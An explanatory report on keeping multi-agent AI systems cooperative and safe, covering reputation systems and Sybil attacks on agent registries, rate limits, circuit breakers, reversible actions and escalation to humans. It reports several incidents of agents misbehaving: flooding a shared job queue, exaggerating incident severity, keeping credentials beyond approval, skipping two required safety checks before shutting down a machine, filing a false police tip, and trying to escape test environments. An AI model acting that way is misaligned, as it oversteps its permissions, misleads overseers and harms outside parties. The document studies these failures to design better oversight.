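If δ is 0.8, the agents can expect five exchanges in all. An honest agent then earns 15 on average, and a cheating agent earns 9. If δ is 0.2, an honest agent earns 3.75 on average, and a cheating agent earns 5.25.

The condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both agents always send junk, neither gains by becoming honest alone. Cooperation also requires that the agents not know which exchange is the last. If they knew, they would cheat in it, which would remove the reason to be honest in the exchange before it, and so on back to the start.

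Agents that rarely meet twice have to rely on what strangers know about them. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) uses a game in which one agent can give up *c* to provide another with a larger benefit *b*. Suppose an agent needs a stranger's help once for every time it is asked to help, and strangers refuse anyone they know to have refused others. If a stranger knows the agent's record with probability *q*, refusing saves *c* but loses *qb* on average, so helping is the better choice if *q* > *c*/*b*. For example, if an agent gives up 1 by checking another agent's code and the other gains 4, helping is better when more than a quarter of strangers know the record.

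The record also has to distinguish cheating from justified refusal. If it counts every refusal as bad, an agent that refuses to help a known cheat damages its own reputation. A rule called simple standing counts a refusal as bad only if the other agent was in good standing, so whoever keeps the record has to know both agents' histories.

Smit and Santos also divided their simulated population into two groups. When the majority did not cooperate, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members. Rules that set different standards for conduct within a group and conduct towards outsiders could lead to cooperation that treated one group unfairly. Agents from different companies might form groups like these.

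### Reputation compared with contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate when such conditions hold. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a pricing game in which sellers can undercut each other, a game about paying into a common fund, and an investment game that depends on trust. They then added one of four mechanisms.

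With repetition, agents met the same partners again. With reputation, partners changed every round, and each agent saw its new partner's last three rounds. An extended version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. A mediator was a program that chose moves for every agent that delegated to it. For example, it might cooperate only if everyone delegated. A contract set payments between agents based on their moves. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

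The table gives each model's average payoff on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 100 if everyone cooperates. A model can score above 100 if others pay it under a contract, and below 0 if others exploit it.

| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
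| None | 7 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 14 | −13 | 9 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
| Reputation | 32 | 38 | 28 | 20 | 33 | 34 | 40 |
| Extended reputation | 23 | 27 | 15 | 9 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| Mediator | 70 | 86 | 87 | 85 | 76 | 24 | 58 |
| Contract | 80 | 56 | 106 | 114 | 83 | 45 | 78 |

Contracts worked best overall, though Claude did better with mediators because it was sometimes too generous under contracts. GPT-4o did best with repetition. It sometimes recognised the best move but picked a move at random to stay unpredictable. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than small differences between models.

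Reputation produced much less cooperation than theory allows. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so cooperation can again be sustained if the chance of another round is at least 0.5, and here it was 0.8. With the simpler record, agents achieved only 41% of the possible gain from cooperation in that game. They achieved 67% in the investment game, 17% in the common-fund game and 4% in the pricing game.

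One reason is that, in the pricing and common-fund games, the models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Agents then defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation brought no benefit. Giving agents the extended record made the results worse, although in theory they need it to recognise when a refusal to cooperate is justified.

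Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Average payoffs rose to 99 with repetition and about 100 with mediators or contracts, but fell to 2 without a mechanism. They could not run this simulation for reputation. The improvement came from replacing the models that handled a mechanism badly, so it doesn't show that those models would learn.

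The high scores for contracts also depend on software that collected every payment. In an open market, someone would have to find the agent that owes money, or its principal, which again requires binding.

Identical agents can also undermine retaliation. An agent that defects normally gains because its partner is still cooperating, but the agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same moment. An agent earns 5 if it defects alone, but when both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

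### Copies and new names

The calculations above assume that each agent has one name and keeps it, which is an unsafe assumption for software. Suppose an agent called Finch has a year of good reviews. Its owner can start a hundred copies under the same name, or replace the model behind the name with a cheaper one. Customers would then rely on reviews of an agent they are not dealing with. The owner can also create a hundred other names and use them to post good reviews of Finch.

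In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain influence. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) showed that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are spread and how well participants coordinate. Chan and colleagues cite the case of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them from fake accounts.

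Permanent retaliation also stops working when agents can easily take new names. In the data exchange, an agent could send junk, earn 5, and return under a new name to a partner that trusts newcomers. It would earn 5 every time instead of 3, no matter how likely further exchanges were.

### Making a new name expensive

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a solution in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players. In the example, a newcomer might have to send good data in its first exchange and accept junk in return, losing 3. If δ is 0.8, an agent that cheats and then changes its name gains 2 today but loses 2.4 on average in the next exchange, so it no longer benefits from cheating.

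Dues require no personal information, but honest newcomers have to pay them too. Friedman and Resnick proved that this burden is largely unavoidable when many players meet at random, can change their names and sometimes make mistakes, because no stable arrangement then sustains significantly more cooperation than dues do.

An entry fee lets others trust newcomers immediately. With the same numbers, the fee has to be at least 2.5, because the agent has only an 80% chance of needing the new name. But an honest agent that expects to earn less than 2.5 in total will stay out, so Friedman and Resnick call the fee a different kind of inefficiency.

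*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) explains why a good reputation may not be enough to stop an agent from cheating unless it also deposits a bond, which is money it loses if it cheats. Reputation attracts more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. Suppose customers entrust an agent with $1,000 at a time, and it would earn $600 more in future profit under its current name than under a new one. If it takes the money and returns under a new name, it gains $400 overall. A bond of more than $400 removes this gain.

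An agent can post a bond that it forfeits if it cheats. Honest agents get the bond back, but they can't use the money while it is locked up, which favours large firms over newcomers with little capital. A bond can preserve anonymity, but someone still has to decide whether an agent cheated, and an honest agent loses its bond if it is wrongly found to have cheated.

Binding every agent's name to a principal makes it possible to carry a bad record over to the principal's next agent, or to take the principal to court. Newcomers need little capital, and a company with a good record could vouch for its new agents. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that collecting identities exposes people to data theft and harassment and may discourage whistleblowers. A trusted intermediary could keep principals' identities secret and reveal them only under agreed conditions, such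 as a legal claim.

The intermediary also has to be competent and honest. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

Friedman and Resnick also describe free pseudonyms that nobody can replace. Encryption would hide who owns a name while preventing the owner from getting a second one. But someone first has to ensure that each person gets only one name. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this usually requires a manual or in-person check, which is slow and expensive for a large system. For agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, since one company may have good reasons to run a thousand agents.

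### Ratings in a public registry

A large public test of these ideas began in January 2026 with Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registries in which agents that have had no previous contact can look each other up. Its identity registry gives each agent an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Other registries hold customers' ratings and independent checks of agents' work. An agent's entry is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation that someone else built.

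*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the identity and rating registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry for independent checks was not yet in use.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
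| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers' ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate them from there. Anyone else can rate an agent without having used it. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind agents usually accept there.

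The standard's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings, which can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)τ − *nm* moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but attackers could still raise an average by adding several perfect scores. For example, if an agent had four ratings averaging 80, four more ratings of 100 would raise its average to 90.

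Honest ratings may also be impossible to compare. Some reviewers scored agents out of 5, some scored them out of 100, and others entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. Shared funding doesn't prove a common owner, because one service may fund many unrelated accounts. But in the largest groups, reviewers also went through long lists of agents giving the same scores and labels, which looks automated. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found many inactive agents and little evidence that agents systematically rate one another.

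The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves better scoring to other services, so the findings apply to the raw ratings, not to every score built from them. Xiong and colleagues also did not establish whether false ratings had cost anyone money. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, though that was 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

### Ratings that are harder to fake

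Xiong and colleagues recommend scoring by the median rating instead of the average, so that an attacker needs about half the ratings to control the score. They would also require evidence of a real transaction and limit influence by principal or source of funds rather than by account. Evidence of payment alone is not enough, because an owner can pay its own agent from a second account and keep the money.

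*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rating a provider according to its links with providers and buyers that a particular buyer already trusts. Payments among an attacker's own accounts count for little unless those accounts connect to that network. The researchers, who work at the digital-currency company Circle, used 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent and was about 23 times as hard as with a standard method that compares buyers' purchases.

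*AgentValve (2026)* limits possible losses instead of trying to identify every false account. A buyer can't tell from a high score how much money is safe to risk, so the system also caps how much trust can flow from honest agents to any part of the network. If honest agents extend $50 of trust to a group of accounts, the group cannot raise that limit by adding a thousand false members.

Both designs rely on existing relationships, which an honest newcomer doesn't have. The newcomer may have to pay dues in another way, by offering its first customers a low price or accepting very small jobs.

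## Rate limits, budgets and reversible actions

Action limits cap how often, how much or how irreversibly an agent may act. They restrict the damage an agent can do whatever its intentions, so they help even when a new agent has no record or an established agent's ratings may be fake. But limits that are safe for each agent alone can fail when many agents share a resource.

### Four kinds of limit

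Suppose a company has an agent that buys spare parts. The company can limit the agent in four ways, and each fails to contain some mistakes that another would.

| Limit | Example | Mistake it contains | Mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Ten orders an hour | A loop that repeats the same order | One huge order |
| Total spending | $5,000 a month | Many small orders that add up | One wrong order for $4,900 |
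| Size of one action | $400 an order | A misplaced decimal point | A large purchase split into small ones |
| Irreversibility | Only orders it can cancel for a day | A wrong part that someone notices that day | A wrong part that nobody notices in time |

### The token bucket

Software often uses a token bucket to limit how frequently an agent can act. Tokens here are permits to act, not units of text. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each action uses one token, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. In *t* seconds, an agent can take at most *b* + *rt* actions, because it starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more.

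If *b* is 5 and *r* is 1, an agent can send five requests at once and then one a second, for a total of 15 in ten seconds. Allowing bursts suits agents because they may reason for a minute and then make several requests together.

If ten such agents use a server that can handle 50 requests in ten seconds, together they may send 150 in that time, although each keeps to its limit. The company could lower the limits to *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.4, so that each agent sends at most five requests in ten seconds. But when only two agents are working, they could then send only ten requests between them, leaving most of the server's capacity unused.

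In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report starting eleven coding agents that shared one account with a model provider. Three agents failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, although the provider could have served all eleven in turn. Agyemang and colleagues believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures.

### Dividing a shared limit

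Suppose that in ten seconds, eight of the ten agents try to send 3 requests each and the other two try to send 40 each. That makes 104 requests, but there is room for only 50.

| Method | Each of the eight gets | Each of the two gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual caps of 5 | 3 | 5 | 16 places go unused |
| One shared cap of 50, first come, first served | Possibly nothing | Up to 40 | The fastest agents can take everything |
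| Queue | 3, after a wait | 40, after a wait | Clearing it takes about 21 seconds |
| Price per request | What its budget allows | What its budget allows | Richer principals can outbid urgent work |
| Fair shares | 3 | 13 | An agent can gain by posing as several |

Under fair shares, no agent gets more than it asks for, and the agents that can't get all they ask for split the remaining capacity equally. An agent that needs 40 requests gains nothing by asking for 80. If the server instead divided its capacity in proportion to what each agent asked for, an agent could get more by exaggerating.

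Agyemang and colleagues combined several methods in a program that sits between the agents and the model provider. It admits a few requests at a time and orders the rest by priority, then by expected size, then by arrival time. It raises the limit on simultaneous requests slightly while the provider responds quickly, and halves the limit after an error. It retries failed requests itself. Each agent has a total token budget. The program warns an agent at 85% of its budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops the agent.

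In simulations with a strict rate limit, all 50 agents failed without the coordinating program, and all 50 completed their work with it. In a simulation of the original incident, 73% of agents failed without the program and 18% failed with it. Retrying was the most important part. With retrying switched off, 7 of 11 agents failed, and with only the cap on simultaneous requests, 9 of 11 failed. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the results probably overstate the benefit for agents that can retry on their own.

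### The flooded job queue

Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, where they competed for capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it is unclear how much work the requests prevented.

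Individual caps would have reduced the traffic. A queue that kept each job's place could also have removed the reason for the traffic, since asking again would not move a job forward. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on good practice, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, motivations and willingness to collaborate.

### When the cap becomes a target

Abdullah X's Resource Commons experiment tested whether showing agents the numerical value of a cap changes their requests. In each of its 960 episodes, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and were worth, then made one request. If the requests totaled more than 100 units, the software divided the capacity in proportion to them.

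In some episodes the software capped every request at 30 units without telling the agents the number, and in others it told them. The table shows how many of the agents that needed less than 30 units requested exactly 30.

| Agents' goal | Number hidden | Number shown | Number shown, with an instruction to request only what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own principal's payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
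| The group's total payoff | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

The effect is small, but it shows that some agents treat a maximum as a suggested amount and that one sentence can correct this. The cap alone could not prevent overload, because four requests for 30 units add up to 120.

Agents that tried to help the group could make the allocation worse. With GPT-4.1 Mini and no cap, the efficiency score was 0.997 when agents served their own principals and 0.825 when they served the group. Some agents had reasoned that helping the group meant requesting enough for everyone. When agents served the group, the score rose to 0.958 with the hidden cap, 0.903 with the visible cap and 0.968 when requests cost more under congestion. Abdullah X made these comparisons after the main analysis and for only one model, so they don't establish that prices work better than caps.

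### Shared resources that can collapse

A server recovers once requests slow down, but overuse can destroy some resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which five agents share such a resource. In the best-known version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. If the agents catch 50 tons from a full lake, it refills. If they catch 60, the stock only recovers to 80 tons, and the largest sustainable catch the next month is 40. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

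Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake, a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell to 33.3%.

Later models do better on average, but not reliably. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them in a harder version of the lake, where an agent permanently drops out if it cannot obtain 7 tons in a round. In 52.5% of runs, the group lasted all twelve rounds without losing an agent. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

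Rehm then let the agents write rules, such as catch limits, as computer code and vote on them. Software enforced the rules that passed. Success rose to 75%, though the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four in five runs, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

The rules helped much less when the lake's capacity shrank to 56 tons. Its sustainable catch was then 28 tons, but five agents needed 35, so any catch limit low enough to preserve the lake was too low to feed everyone. Only 1 of 40 groups succeeded with self-written rules, and none did without them. When Rehm gave the groups a reserve of 100 tons, enough to cover the 7-ton gap for fourteen rounds, 11 of 40 succeeded. The others had a large enough reserve too, but failed mostly because the agents still had to pass a rule to distribute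 it.

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model managed electricity for separate users who shared a reserve. The copies could not communicate with each other. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three drained the reserve too far, although a calculated strategy could have sustained it. The study did not test enforced caps, but it shows that agents that share well when there is plenty may not do so under scarcity.

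Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails when organisations compete, because an agent that holds back loses out to those that don't. They recommend that the shared system itself set prices, quotas or rations.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops activity when a system shows signs of failure. In Agyemang and colleagues' program, it is "closed" in normal operation and lets requests through. If at least half of the recent requests fail, it opens and rejects everything for ten seconds. It then becomes "half-open" and lets one test request through. The breaker closes again if that request succeeds and reopens if it fails.

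Stock exchanges provide the best-documented precedent. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then quickly recovered. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, one fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices began to recover, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

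The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own software, but an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee warned five seconds might be too short after major news. The pause also covered only one market. Regulators and exchanges soon introduced trial circuit breakers for individual shares.

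A pause may help less with language-model agents. The five-second pause in 2010 gave different traders time to reconsider and place new orders, but copies of one model with the same information may reach the same decision again when the pause ends. Five seconds may also be too short for an agent to reason about what has changed.

Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers for individual agents and for the whole group, with responses that range from slowing agents down to stopping them all. They would keep the group's trigger conditions secret so that agents can't stay just below them. The conditions may not stay secret, since Chen's agents inferred a hidden rule from its effects. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest agents to avoid triggering a halt by accident.

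### Making actions reversible

Halting agents prevents further damage but doesn't undo what they have already done. With a staged commit, an agent's change becomes final only after several steps. Suppose an agent tries to delete 400 old customer records. The software first runs the deletion on a copy and lists the effects. It then hides ten of the real records, checks that nothing breaks, hides the rest, and erases all 400 after 30 days. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore them.

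A preview can miss delayed effects. Rehm's software ran each proposed rule on a copy of the simulation and showed the voting agents what would change immediately. In a separate test, agents approved a rule in 8% of votes when the preview named the agent it would remove, and in 55% when the preview didn't show the removal because it would happen only in a later round. In about two thirds of the votes on the delayed version, the agents mentioned the removal in their reasons, so many approved it knowingly. A preview should therefore also show what a change could do later, but even that may not stop agents from approving it.

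A cancellation window gives the principal time to reverse an action the agent has already taken. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its agent spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The window would let the company cancel the purchase, but only if someone noticed the problem in time. It would also delay every legitimate sale.

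Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Suppose one agent enters wrong prices at noon, another corrects customers' addresses at one, and someone notices the prices at two. Restoring a backup from just before noon would also erase the address corrections. If the system recorded which agent made each change, it could undo the first agent's changes and keep the second's. But a third agent may already have sent customers invoices with the wrong prices. Rollback can't recall those invoices, though the company can issue refunds.

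A designer can set generous limits for actions that are easy to undo and strict ones for the rest. An agent might be allowed to hide 1,000 records an hour but permanently erase only ten a day, or it might need a person's approval to erase any.

### A limit that blocks an urgent repair

Suppose an agent is limited to restarting five servers an hour, so that a faulty agent can't take down the whole system. If 40 servers crash, an agent that could have repaired them all in minutes would need about seven hours because of the limit. Raising the limit permanently would remove the protection. Allowing more restarts in an emergency would help, but an agent could falsely claim an emergency, as some did in Kanchi's incident queue.

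A better limit would count only the actions that can cause the harm. Restarting a server that has already crashed can't take it offline, so the limit could apply only to restarts of servers that are still running. Separate monitoring software would have to determine which servers are running, because the agent could misreport this.

A spending limit can also stop a repair halfway, which may be worse than never starting it. Before the agent begins, the system should check that enough budget remains to finish the repair or undo it.

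### Copies that multiply a quota

If every agent gets its own token bucket or fair share, an agent can multiply its quota by starting copies of itself. The copies should draw on the bucket of the agent that started them, just as money passed to a subagent comes out of the budget of the agent that passed it. Because even idle copies use memory, the platform can also cap the number of agents, as Agyemang and colleagues' design does.

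Inside one company, software can record which agent started which. In an open environment, a principal can register copies as unrelated agents, so limits on each principal depend on reliable identities. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. That is about 88 agents per principal, so a quota for each agent would give the average principal about 88 quotas.

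### Everyone returns at once

A halt can cause a second overload when it ends. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a test in which 100 requests moved at once to a backup service that accepted 15 a minute. The service accepted a few and rejected the rest, which were all retried together exactly two seconds later. This repeated until the researchers lengthened the wait after each failure and added a random delay. A run of 750 requests then finished without a dropped connection. *FailureAtlas* (2026) recommends the same remedy together with a circuit breaker for the whole system, but cites the same tests as evidence.

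Longer waits don't create capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests need more than six minutes however well the agents space them. The random delay also has to be large enough. In Agyemang and colleagues' formula, the wait before retry *k*, counting from zero, is

*d*ₖ = min(*d*ₘₐₓ, *d* × 2ᵏ + *U*),

where *d* is the basic wait, *d*ₘₐₓ is the longest wait allowed and *U* is a random delay between 0 and *d*. If *d* is two seconds, the first waits last 2 to 4 seconds, then 4 to 6, then 8 to 10. Agents that fail at the same moment will therefore all return within the same two seconds. Their program avoids a stampede because every retry also has to pass through its cap on simultaneous requests.

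Token buckets can make the restart worse because they refill during the halt. After a five-second halt, the ten agents from the earlier example have full buckets and can together send 50 requests at once, which is ten seconds' work for the server. Emptying the buckets before the restart prevents this burst. But the agents then gain ten permits a second between them, twice what the server can handle, so they also need a shared cap. The system can set that cap low at first and raise it as requests succeed, since one successful test request doesn't show that the server can handle all ten agents.

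## Escalation to a human

An action limit can stop an agent, but it doesn't determine what should happen next. If two agents have conflicting instructions, or an agent lacks the information to continue safely, a person may have to choose. People can make far fewer such decisions than agents take actions, so designers have to choose which decisions reach a person and what happens if nobody answers.

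### Approval, interruption, escalation and appeal

A person can step in before, during or after an agent's action. With approval, the agent waits for a person's consent before it acts. With interruption, a person or monitoring software stops the agent while it works. With escalation, the agent itself stops and hands the decision to a person. With appeal, someone affected by the action asks for a review afterwards.

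| | Who starts it | Example in Ruth and Daniel's repository | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A rule that covers the action | Ruth has to agree before her agent changes logging calls | People stop reading the requests |
| Interruption | A person or monitoring software | Software sees both agents rewriting the same lines and pauses them | The earlier edits remain |
| Escalation | The agent | Ruth's agent finds recent changes it didn't make and asks her about them | The agent has to recognise the problem |
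| Appeal | Anyone the action affected | Daniel objects that his logging change has disappeared | He has to notice first |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that interrupts models automatically. It monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody has to be watching at that moment, but someone still has to find out what the agent did earlier.

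Appeals work only if the people affected know that an agent acted. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Requiring approval before an agent submits a form to an outside organisation would have suited this case better than an appeals process.

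### Two lorries and one loading bay

Suppose a port's booking system mistakenly gives two haulage firms' agents the same loading bay at 14:00. Each agent asks its firm's manager whether to go ahead. Each manager sees a valid booking and says yes, so both firms send a lorry to the bay. Both agents consulted a person, but neither manager could give orders to the other firm.

A usable escalation path needs five things, and the port would have to provide most of them.

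| Requirement | At the port | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger | The booking system detects two bookings for one bay | Each agent sees only its own booking and has no reason to stop |
| A named person with authority over every agent involved | The port's duty manager, whose decisions both firms accepted when they registered | Two managers give conflicting answers |
| The facts | Both bookings from the port's log, and what each load would lose by waiting | The manager relies on whichever agent argues better |
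| A time limit | 13:30, while both lorries can still change their plans | The decision comes too late |
| A safe default | The earlier booking keeps the bay, and the other lorry gets the next free one | Both lorries wait, or both drive in |

The default affects how the agents behave before anyone answers. If the first lorry to arrive kept the bay, an agent could gain by sending its lorry early and replying slowly to the manager's questions. With the default in the table, the agent with the earlier booking can still gain by stalling. So if an agent doesn't reply, the manager should be able to decide from the port's own records. An agent might also exaggerate how quickly its fish will spoil, as some agents exaggerated the severity of their incidents in Kanchi's queue.

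The manager also needs to know what a decision will allow the agent to do. Microsoft describes an early test of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The agent's login had expired, so it reconstructed the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new credentials for later use. The researcher took part, but a login screen doesn't show that the agent will keep the credentials.

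If the firms met in an open environment, there would be no duty manager. They could name an arbitrator in advance, but once a dispute begins, the firm in the stronger position has little reason to agree to one. Until their managers settle the dispute, the most each agent can do is avoid actions it cannot undo.

In 2025 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described a more dangerous version of this problem, in which two states' agents for cyber attack and defence might each learn that aggression works and drive each other into a spiral of attacks. Each state could interrupt its own agent, but no person has authority over both. SIPRI notes that AI companies already use monitoring that calls in a person when an agent crosses a set threshold, but this usually covers only one company's models or agents.

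### How many cases people can handle

Suppose 200 agents each escalate once every two hours, and each case takes three minutes to review. The resulting 100 cases an hour require 300 minutes of work, exactly what five reviewers can provide without a break. The queue will still grow, because cases arrive irregularly and the reviewers have no spare capacity to make up for time they spend idle when few cases come in.

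A sixth reviewer reduces the workload to 83% of capacity, and this small amount of slack greatly shortens the wait. If cases arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait falls to just under two minutes.

But agents that share a system don't escalate independently. If a shared server fails, all 200 may ask for help at once, and six reviewers would need 100 minutes for those cases alone. One of the failures Reid and colleagues list for groups of agents is oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. Software could reduce this risk by detecting that the 200 reports have one cause and merging them into one case.

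If each agent stops until a reviewer answers, the review queue can't grow forever, because a waiting agent sends no new cases. But the reviewers then set the pace of all the agents' work. An agent that holds a lock while it waits also delays any other agent that needs the lock, even one that hasn't escalated anything.

### How carefully people review requests

Coding agents provide the best data on how people respond to approval requests. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and gave a figure of 97% in the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests probably concerned harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

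Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. They also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a guard based on a language model reviews actions in place of the user. The table shows how many of the dangerous commands the testers and auto mode each stopped.

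| | Guard blocked it | Guard allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the guard blocked 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the guard alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the example with 200 agents and five reviewers, each reviewer handles 20 cases an hour and would reach 50 after two and a half hours. But these reviewers spend three minutes on each case, so they might stay alert for longer than the testers, who clicked through short prompts.

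The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents run longer. Data from real sessions support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks.

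About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore get less review than its policy suggests.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. Some of them probably saw no danger and wanted a different feature, but they must have read the plan.

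### Choosing what reaches a person

Microsoft argues that if every meaningful action needs approval, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". Azure SRE Agent can currently read data without asking, but it needs approval for every change and cannot delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, because it treats restarting a spare test machine the same as restarting one that customers depend on.

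Microsoft is building a guard that decides whether an operation needs a person's approval, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard could let an agent restart a test machine that has clearly stopped responding, but it would require approval if the machine were critical or the evidence were out of date.

Approving only a plan would also leave a gap, because the agent may not follow it. Microsoft had instructed its agent to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, so it shut the machine down without the last two checks. Anyone who had approved the plan would have approved a shutdown only after all five. The approval policy also didn't cover the route that the agent used.

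In that case, the missing check should have triggered an escalation to a human, and the machine should have stayed on by default. Running it for an extra hour costs little, but shutting down the wrong machine could interrupt a service. Stopping work is not always the safe default for an agent, though, because a half-finished repair can be worse than no repair.

Claude Code has a more complete escalation path. When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user. If it has no way to reach a user, it ends the process.

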